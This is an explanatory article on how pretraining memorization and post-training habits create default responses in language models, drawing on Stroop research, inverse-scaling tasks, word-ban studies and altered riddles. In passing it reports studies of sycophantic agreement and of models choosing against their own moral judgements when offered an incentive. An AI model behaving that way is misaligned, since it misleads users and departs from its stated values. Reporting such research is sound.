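# Two sources of default responses in language models: text memorized in pretraining and habits formed in post-training

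## How training makes one response come first

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It often produces a default response. When asked to finish a well-known proverb with new words, it may still give the usual ending, and when asked for a joke in several separate requests, it may tell the same one. Some of these defaults come from text that was common in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Others come from *post-training*, the later stages in which a developer turns the model into an assistant.

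Psychologists have long studied something similar in people, which they call a *prepotent response*. It is the response a person tends to give first and has to hold back to give a different one.

### Prepotent responses in people

The psychologist John Ridley Stroop published the best-known demonstration in English in 1935. In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as GREEN in red ink. Most people can do this, but slowly. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland report in *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (1990) that reading a colour word takes about 350 to 450 milliseconds, naming a patch of colour takes 550 to 650, and a conflicting word usually adds about 100 to the naming time. Ink colour has almost no effect on reading the word, even when the colour appears 400 milliseconds earlier, so faster processing alone cannot explain the word's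 advantage.

The usual explanation for why one response comes first is that it has been practiced more. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, describe word-reading as "more practiced and hence more prepotent" than colour-naming. Cohen and colleagues recount a supporting experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, in which participants learned to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. At first the ink colour disrupted their naming of the shapes, while the shapes had no effect on their naming of the ink. After 20 days of practice the pattern had reversed. Prepotency is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the competing response.

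Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network with one pathway for words and another for colours, and trained it on words ten times as often as on colours. The word pathway developed stronger connections, and the network reproduced the human pattern of interference. The instruction to name the colour was an extra input that made the colour pathway more responsive. Some activity still passed through the word pathway, which slowed the answer but didn't determine it.

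Psychologists give two accounts of how a response becomes dominant, one based on repetition and the other on reward. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes both. On the first account, habits are links between a situation and a response that form as a person repeats the response. On the second, they are stored estimates of how much reward an action has brought in the past. *Behavioral Inhibition, Sustained Attention, and Executive Functions* (Barkley, 1997) uses reward to define a prepotent response, as one that brings immediate reinforcement or has been associated with reinforcement before.

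Repetition and reward are hard to separate in everyday life because people mostly repeat what is rewarded. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separated how often participants chose an option from how much it was worth, and added a task with no external reward. More frequent choices in training led to stronger habits at test, which suggests that repetition can be enough to form a habit. But the laboratory measures of habit they compared showed no sign of measuring the same thing, so the result does not settle what a habit is.

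Language models offer a loose parallel, since pretraining works by repetition and much of post-training works by reward. The parallel is only functional. Training makes one response more likely than the alternatives, and a prompt may then require one of those alternatives. This does not imply that a model feels an urge or tries to resist one.

Results from a text version of the Stroop task call for some caution. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests with human scores for comparison, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while human accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the excess over humans was only about 9 percentage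 points, and only four models showed it. In a go/no-go task, none of those nine ever responded when it should have stayed silent, whereas people did so 21.4% of the time. Text also removes the time pressure and physical movements of the original tasks. Even in humans, it is doubtful that holding back is a single ability. Khng and Lee found that reaction-time measures from the Stroop task and from a task of stopping on a signal were generally unrelated in 178 adolescents.

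### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *s* is the score of a token, its probability is

p(token) = exp(s / T) / (sum of exp(s′ / T) over all tokens),

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or developer chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This is *sampling*. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1 the leading token comes up 88% of the time; at 0.5 it comes up 98% of the time, and at 2 about 73%. Raising the temperature gives the runner-up more of a chance, though only if the gap is modest. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned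 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, met gaps of more than 14, or over a million to one, which no temperature on offer to users could undo.

Pretraining sets these scores. The model predicts each next token in real text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists the usual material as web pages, which often make up a large share, textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic text. Whatever tends to follow a given context in that material becomes more probable in that context. This produces a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

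The first step of post-training is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with answers to imitate. As Chan and colleagues explain, special markers show where the request ends and the answer begins, and only the answer's tokens are used to adjust the model. Like pretraining, SFT works by repetition, but on a much narrower range of text. The model can pick up a phrase that keeps appearing in the example answers.

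The next stage is *preference optimization*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score any answer. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left unchecked, this process could find odd answers that score well without being good. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes the standard remedy, a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more probable than it was in the reference model, so training can more easily make a response common if the starting model already gave it fairly often than if it almost never did.

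*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as its baseline. The preferences can come from people or from language models. Song notes that developers increasingly use language models as judges, and that these judges have their own biases, including one toward longer answers.

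In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, for example by checking whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The program doesn't score wording, but training adjusts the probability of the whole answer, so a phrase that happens to accompany correct answers can become more probable too.

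A *post-training habit* is a tendency that any of these stages creates or strengthens. The term does not imply that the model wants anything. Sometimes the effect is wider, and a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers where many would be acceptable. Researchers call this *mode collapse*.

### Memorized text and frequent patterns

A response from pretraining can come first for two reasons, which are easily confused. One is *memorization*, the ability to reproduce a particular training text exactly or nearly exactly. A model that receives the first line of a famous poem and supplies the second has memorized that passage. The other, broader reason is the influence of frequent patterns. A model can strongly favor a continuation that never appeared in its training data because similar continuations were common there.

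An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows how strong this pull can be. They gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the models mostly concluded, correctly, that Sam made dinner. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", nothing could be concluded about Ann, but most of the models still stated that Ann had lunch. The researchers combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to produce 7,600 prompts of each kind, and the models are very unlikely to have seen more than a handful of these sentences before. Chan and colleagues propose that the models have a simple habit of finding the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. This habit gives a valid conclusion in the first case and a fallacy in the second.

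A proverb involves both memorized text and a frequent pattern. The training data repeats its exact words many times and also contains many other sentences in which a stock opening leads to a stock ending. Either can make the usual ending almost certain, so probability alone doesn't separate them. Changing the words is more informative, because the preference for the usual ending should weaken if it depends on a memorized string, whereas a frequent pattern should carry over to other sentences with the same structure.

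### Tracing a default to its source

The most direct way to trace a default is to check whether the base model already has it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) explains that a tendency present in the base model comes from pretraining, while one that appears only in the post-trained model points to post-training. Often both stages contribute, as the study found on a small scale in OLMo-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. It measured how far models' choices in moral scenarios departed from their own judgements of what was right, and how much an incentive widened that gap. In the base version of OLMo-3, the incentive already added 0.017 to the gap, in units of probability. Preference optimization then shifted choices by 0.011 towards the advantageous option, even when nothing was at stake.

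What triggers the response also matters. The ending of a proverb depends on the beginning as a cue, but a word the model uses habitually may turn up in a cover letter, a poem or a meeting summary. The useful quantity here is the *baseline probability*, or how likely the model is to give the response when nothing in the prompt forbids it. A default from a particular text should have a high baseline after one cue and a very low one elsewhere. A post-training habit can have a moderate baseline almost everywhere, because the training that produced it covered many kinds of request.

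A user can try to override a default response by forbidding it, showing a few examples of a different response, or rewording the request to remove the cue that triggers it. If a few examples are enough to bring out another answer, the model could already give that answer but ranked it lower. If rewording works where forbidding the default fails, the cue is probably the cause. If the default persists through all three, either it is more deeply ingrained or the model lacks a good alternative.

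### Why base models and assistants are hard to compare

All of this relies on comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, but the comparison can't fully separate the two sources, because post-training starts from the base model's parameters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined what happens inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B when it goes along with a wrong opinion in the prompt. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, bring the stated opinion into the answer, and they already did so in the base model. After post-training, the ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the factual answer hardly changed. Choosing the heads that are strongest after training somewhat exaggerates the growth, but a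 line fitted through the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which also suggests that their effect grew.

Even the assistant's character seems to draw on pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant persona. Pushing the activity of the matching base models in that direction made them describe themselves more like helpful kinds of people. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurred because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, developers often mix instructions and model answers into the pretraining data. A base model may therefore have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training.

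The other difficulty is that post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. A base model can often pick up a task from a few examples, but, as *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) points out, it cannot follow arbitrary instructions. Suppose a base model gives the usual ending of a proverb despite a request for a new one. The default may be very strong, or the model may have treated the request as another sentence to continue. Chan and colleagues call this the "instruction-following confound". They point out that a base model may even answer a question wrongly and then explain why the answer is wrong, and that this is a good continuation because a textbook might do the same.

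Prompt format also complicates comparisons between a base model and the assistant trained from it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the researchers used plain text for the base model and kept the chat format for the assistant. On questions about the model's own nature, the word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the assistant's, while "philosophy" rose from below the 9% noise floor to 34%. The rise in "experience" looks like amplification of an existing tendency and the rise in "philosophy" more like a new habit, but the difference in format could account for part of either.

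Researchers have found ways to compare base and post-trained models more fairly. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave both the same six worked examples before each test item, without a chat format. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like language, took 20 frustrated answers from a post-trained Gemma model, cut each off either after 20 tokens or at the first sign of emotion, and had base and post-trained models from three families continue from there. Both methods have problems. Examples can teach a model to copy their format or their mix of answers instead of the task. Plain text suits the base model but can misrepresent the assistant, as *Principled Under Pressure* warns. The safest course is to test the assistant twice, once in the base model's format for a fair comparison and once in the chat format that its users see.

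## Familiar phrases completed against an instruction

Most English speakers can finish the proverb "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", and so can most language models. A task called Memo Trap tests whether a model can follow an instruction to end such a phrase differently. The prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". A program marks the answer correct if the model gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder", so guessing would be right half the time. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes 936 items of this kind. In a random sample, human answers matched the intended ones every time.

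### Larger models and the familiar ending

Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted Memo Trap to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. This pattern, called *inverse scaling*, is unusual because models generally improve with more parameters and training data. The organizers tested several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others, most of them base models. In most series, accuracy on Memo Trap fell with every increase in scale. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM recovered slightly at the largest sizes, but overall both still fell from above chance to below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than any of the GPT-3 models.

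McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. But the small models were not necessarily good at following the instruction. The smallest PaLM model scored 54.6%, close to guessing, and may have assigned "fonder" a lower probability. On this reading, as models grew, they became more likely to produce the memorized ending before they became better at overriding it.

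In Resisting Correction, another of the 11 winning tasks, a model must copy a sentence that contains a small oddity. The prompt gives the instruction and a few examples of exact copying, followed by a sentence such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions". The program checks whether the model prefers "prios" or the corrected "priors". Other items change one word of a famous quotation. A model could hardly have memorized the sentence about "prios", so the default there must come from the frequent pattern of correct spelling.

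Small models usually copied the error, and larger ones corrected it more often. The trend partly reversed in four series, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one in which the largest model did better than the smallest. Performance declined more steeply with size in two post-trained series, Anthropic's RLHF models and OpenAI's FeedME models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated model outputs. Post-training may therefore have strengthened the tendency to correct errors, which is useful in most of an assistant's work. The prompt format may also have contributed, because McKenzie and colleagues gave the Anthropic models plain text although Anthropic had trained them on dialogue.

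The same conflict appears in *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a later collection of instructions that go against training conventions. One prompt asks for a passage with typos in six listed adjectives. In the study's example of a failure, the model misspelled only some of them.

### One example, or time to reason

The contest results soon proved a poor guide to larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew, although on both named tasks the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

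When the researchers added one worked example to each prompt, the four remaining curves became flat or U-shaped. One was for Redefine, a task in which the prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. Memo Trap's curve was already U-shaped, but the example helped there too, as the PaLM results show (accuracy in percent).

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
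| Memo Trap, instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one random example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap, one fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, fixed example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine, instruction only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one random example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Resisting Correction, original prompt | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
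| Resisting Correction, one more example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |

Accuracy depended a good deal on the choice of example. In the "random" rows, each test item came with a different example from the same dataset, while in the "fixed" rows every item came with the same one. At 62 billion parameters, accuracy was 44.1% with random examples and 69.7% with the fixed one. Adding a written explanation to the fixed example, so that the model also reasoned before answering, raised accuracy further in all but the smallest model. Those scores are not strictly comparable with the others, because the model had to write out its answer instead of ranking two options. The smallest model's 4.5% probably reflects an inability to reason in writing more than a preference for the proverb.

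Wei and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which for Memo Trap is reciting the quotation. Small models can do neither the intended task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and the largest begin to ignore it. They did not test this directly, but one example could hardly have taught a model the word "heavy" or how to end a sentence with it. The larger PaLM models could evidently produce the unusual ending, but ranked it below the familiar one until the prompt made the task clear.

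More recent models can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of this reasoning in three of them. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more accurate as they reasoned for longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with reasoning than without it, and its accuracy held steady as the reasoning grew longer. On Resisting Correction, all three models improved with reasoning. Users cannot switch off reasoning in o3 and o4-mini, so it remains possible that these models would also do better on Memo Trap with no reasoning than with a little.

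### How often a default survives a ban

Memo Trap gives the model a new ending to use, while a ban only rules out the old one. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often a model breaks a ban on a single word, and how the rate depends on the strength of the default. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters.

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one expected word as its answer. There were 500 of each of five types:

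- idioms ("Spill the ___")
- facts ("The capital of France is ___")
- common sense (what a hammer drives in)
- "creative" prompts whose context points to one answer (the colour of the sky at noon)
- surreal sentences with a missing word

Another language model answered every candidate prompt without seeing the expected word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Rana deliberately included both weak and strong defaults in the final selection.

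Each prompt had two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and the second added "Do not use the word" followed by the expected answer. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban at temperature 1, 40,000 in total, and counted a violation whenever the banned word appeared.

Rana measures the strength of the default by its baseline probability, P₀, which the study calls "semantic pressure". Here that means the probability that the answer's first word is the expected one:

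P₀ = sum over spellings *v* of P(*v*) × P(the word ends after *v*).

The spellings differ in capital letters and in whether a space comes first. The second factor ensures that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. Rana then fitted a curve for the probability of a violation:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a weak default with P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and σ(−2.674) is about 0.06, so the model breaks the ban about 6% of the time. For a strong default with P₀ = 0.9, the expression is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, which gives about 39%. The observed rates follow the same pattern.

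| Baseline probability P₀ | Prompts | Observed violations | Formula at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The model therefore produces a banned word much more often when that word is a strong default than when it is a weak one, but the ban still has a large effect. A word that the model would otherwise give nine times in ten appears about four times in ten under the ban. Even at P₀ = 1, the formula gives a probability of only 45%.

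The formula accounts for 93% of the variation among the five averages in the table, but it fits individual samples poorly (a pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 1 would be perfect). The ban can have quite different effects on two prompts with equally strong defaults. Rana pools the five types of prompt, so the results do not show whether a ban is less effective for idioms, which are closest to Memo Trap, than for facts.

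All these figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version had several errors, including a measure of P₀ that counted overlapping spellings more than once, and Rana reran every experiment with corrected code.

### What happens inside the model

To find out why some bans fail, Rana sorted the prompts by the model's most probable answer under the ban. If that answer contained the banned word, Rana counted the prompt as a failure. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

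Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. When prompts with similar P₀ are compared, across all levels of P₀, the reduction was 0.63 smaller in failures. Rana acknowledges that some of this gap is true by definition, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remains probable. The two groups look almost the same without the ban, which is more informative because it shows that the difference between them comes from how the model processes the instruction.

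Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. A technique called the *logit lens* estimates what the model would answer if it stopped after a given layer. Up to layer 21 the expected word had almost no probability in any condition. It emerged only in layers 22 to 27, and there the two groups separated. For strong defaults under the ban, the probability in successes peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86. (These figures count only the word's first token, which other words may share, so they can be higher than the probability of the whole word.)

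Besides attention, each layer has a *feed-forward network*, which processes each position separately. Rana calculated how much each changed the banned word's score. In the last layer, for strong defaults, the feed-forward network added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Most of the difference between successes and failures therefore came from the feed-forward network.

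These are correlations, so Rana also intervened on the model's internal state. In 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana replaced the state at the point of answering, one layer at a time, with the state from the version of the prompt without the ban. Doing this in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, the banned word's probability rose by at most 0.07 for layers up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

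The last figure adds little, although it looks like the strongest evidence. After layer 27 the model only converts its internal state into probabilities, so replacing that state restores the answer it would have given without the ban. The results from earlier layers are more useful for locating when suppression happens. When the state was replaced before layer 26, later layers could still use the instruction from elsewhere in the prompt to suppress the word again. Much of the suppression therefore seems to happen in the final layers.

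When the ban failed, the same intervention lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban had raised it. The 250 prompts are not representative, so this doesn't show that bans typically backfire when they fail. Rana chose equal numbers from each range of P₀, so only a fifth of these failures involved strong defaults, compared with 70% in the full set. With strong defaults, the ban usually lowered the word's probability slightly even when it failed.

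### Does naming the word backfire?

Banning a word can make a language model more likely to use it, because the ban mentions the word. This is a popular explanation for failed bans, but Rana's data show that it is not the usual reason. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who may think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, which together make up about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or one in six. The ban both raised the probability and ended in a violation in only 170 prompts, about 7%.

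The effect matters most for weak defaults. When P₀ was below 0.2, only 62 of 1,004 prompts failed, but in those 62 the ban had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In those cases, the model would probably not have used the word if it had not appeared in the prompt.

Rana also tested a more specific version of the explanation, in which the model attends to the banned word and neglects the "Do not" before it. The model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this pattern cannot explain why bans fail.

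Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that in most of the models, though not GPT-OSS-20B, the forbidden word became more probable straight after the instruction.

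Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Rana compared each prompt with the same prompt without a ban. For their main measure, Mann and colleagues compared the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Models tend to repeat recent words, so the probability could fall with distance even if the "do not" had no effect. In addition, several of the nine models were base models, which may not follow instructions at all.

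Mentioning a word leaves a trace in a model's internal activity, and forbidding the word weakens that trace but does not remove it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from this activity. It was easiest to recover when the prompt had mentioned it normally, somewhat harder when the prompt had told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt had not mentioned it.

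Rana recommends leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction where possible, for instance by asking a model not to mention any cities instead of telling it not to say "Paris". This could plausibly help when the default is weak, but Rana did not test it, and it probably would not help much when the model was already likely to say "Paris".

### Bans that leave room for another answer

Rana's task is unusually hard in that it can leave the model with no good answer, as when a question asks for the capital of France in one word and forbids "Paris". A violation may therefore reflect the strength of the default, the lack of an alternative, or both. A longer answer gives the model more ways to avoid the forbidden word.

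The game of Taboo offers such a test, because a player has to describe a word without using a list of closely related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to describe the target words from 194 Italian Taboo cards in up to 30 words each. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, only 34% of the descriptions from Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided them. When the prompt listed and banned them, 91% did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched off, the share rose from 25% to 72%. With reasoning switched on, it reached 97% under the ban.

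These defaults were also strong, since most descriptions contained a forbidden word when nothing ruled it out. But naming the words in the ban clearly helped. When the researchers instead pushed Gemma's internal activity away from the forbidden concepts, without naming the words, only 56% of descriptions followed the rules. Blocking the forbidden tokens during generation worked best, with up to 98.5% compliance, though this prevents the model from using a word without changing its tendency to choose it.

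In tests of the larger commercial models of 2026, the number of violations also depends on what researchers count as one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) covers 15 models and includes a test that bans a letter of the alphabet. An automatic check flagged every response containing the letter, and the researchers then sorted the failures by cause. Of GPT-5.5's 58 failures, 50 were refusals that used the letter while explaining that the task was not feasible, and the other 8 were ordinary violations. Ordinary violations made up 144 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 204 failures and 72 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146. In another 46 of Claude's failures, the model had restated the rule using the forbidden letter.

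A letter isn't tied to any one familiar phrase, so this is not a direct successor to Memo Trap. Neither is an em dash, which can appear in almost any sentence. But the results suggest that a banned item can appear for reasons other than a default overriding the instruction.

An alternative also needs enough support from the prompt. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning, much as Redefine does. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. The correct answer is "forest", and the familiar association is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". In one small Gemma model, "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control, but only about 3,000 times as probable when the defined word was "doctor". The model would still answer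 correctly almost every time, so an accuracy test would not detect the interference.

Wang then tested five small models on words redefined as their opposites, copying internal activity from control prompts into conflict prompts. When the activity came from the matching control, the correct answer regained nearly all of its lead over the familiar one. When the part representing the new meaning came from a different item, the familiar answer still became less probable, but the correct answer's probability fell even more, so weakening a default is not enough to produce the requested answer.

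Supporting text can help provide that strength. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a memorized fact. A coherent paragraph supporting the new claim made every model more likely to follow the prompt. Unrelated prose had no consistent effect, raising reliance on the prompt by as much as 64 percentage points in one model and lowering it by 39 in another.

### Evidence from base models

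The study shows how defaults of different strengths respond to a ban, but it can't show that pretraining produced them, because Rana measured P₀ in a post-trained model. The ending of "Spill the beans" very probably came from pretraining. Post-training may have contributed to the expected words in the surreal sentences, though, and it could have strengthened or weakened any of these defaults. Measuring P₀ for the same prompts in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would help settle this.

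The Memo Trap results provide more direct evidence that pretraining is enough to produce a preference for the familiar ending, because most of the models were base models and showed it without any post-training. The results are less informative about how hard that preference is to override, since poor instruction-following could also explain the failures. PaLM improved after a single example, which suggests that poor instruction-following was part of the problem.

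Wang tested 11 models, both base and post-trained, and used a control that reduces this difficulty, since a base model that ignored definitions altogether would also ignore them in the control. Familiar meanings interfered in every model, and the average effect was largest in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Alibaba made the model Rana studied. Except where the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, stronger associations caused more interference, which fits Rana's finding about P₀. After allowing for other differences, interference was smaller in post-trained models and in larger ones. For this kind of default, at least, post-training seems to have made the familiar response easier to override, whereas in Resisting Correction post-training may have made overriding it harder.

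## Riddles and coded messages with unfamiliar answers

A familiar answer can interfere with the correct one even when the prompt doesn't forbid anything. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the explanation is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. A model that learned the original may still answer that Friday is the horse's name.

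### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) define a *riddle riddle* as a question that looks like a popular riddle but needs only a literal reading. They found 30 riddles on the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They then asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none used an extended reasoning mode.

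The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the literal versions. A group of 100 adults showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the literal versions correctly. The lenient scoring accepted unintended answers that made logical sense, so a model could get credit for answering that a horse was named after a day of the week. Stricter scoring gave the same pattern.

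The models had probably seen most of the genuine riddles with their solutions, so their score may partly measure recall rather than how well they solve riddles. The human score avoids this problem because the researchers discarded the few answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The literal versions allow a fairer comparison, since neither people nor models are likely to have seen them before.

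To check for recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A longer opening would have left little more than a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. Two models reproduced 43% of the riddles nearly verbatim. All nine could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were some riddles that no model could complete. The table shows recall and accuracy in percent.

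| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on literal versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
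| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

### A stored answer or a habit of finding tricks

Two explanations fit the errors on the literal versions. The wording may lead the model to repeat the memorized answer to the original riddle, or it may just sound like a riddle, which makes some clever answer more probable even if the original was not in its training data.

The first explanation implies memorization, most likely in pretraining, because popular riddles and their solutions are all over the web. The second is harder to trace to one stage. Pretraining could produce the habit because riddle-like openings in ordinary text usually lead to trick answers. Post-training could also produce or strengthen it, for example if raters preferred clever answers or the training examples included many puzzles.

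There is good evidence that the models recall some stored answers. Fascendini and colleagues compared how closely each model reproduced each riddle with how well it answered the riddle and its literal version, controlling for differences between models and between riddles. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the riddle and 24% lower odds of answering the literal version correctly. The table suggests the same. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, models that recalled at least 27% of the riddles scored 35% to 47% on the literal versions, and those that recalled 10% or less scored 50% to 57%.

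But recall of the exact text can't fully explain the errors. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle nearly verbatim and still missed about half of the literal versions. The test probably understates what Qwen3.5 had learned, since the model gave close paraphrases of many riddles, and a model can store a solution without the exact wording of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as any model and still answered 86% of the literal versions correctly, so a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always default to the memorized answer.

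The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by the kind of reasoning behind them. On the literal versions, 90.8% of the models' errors came from what they call inventive reasoning, such as wordplay or an unusual reading of the question. This figure doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because the original riddle's answer and a newly invented trick both count as inventive. The low share of literal errors is also unsurprising, since a question like what to call a fly with wings is hard to get wrong when read literally. Counting how many wrong answers matched the original riddle's answer would be more informative.

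Another way to separate the explanations is to keep a question's logic and change its setting. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using well-known puzzles they had first made trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and with these numbers they can't. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is an easy yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

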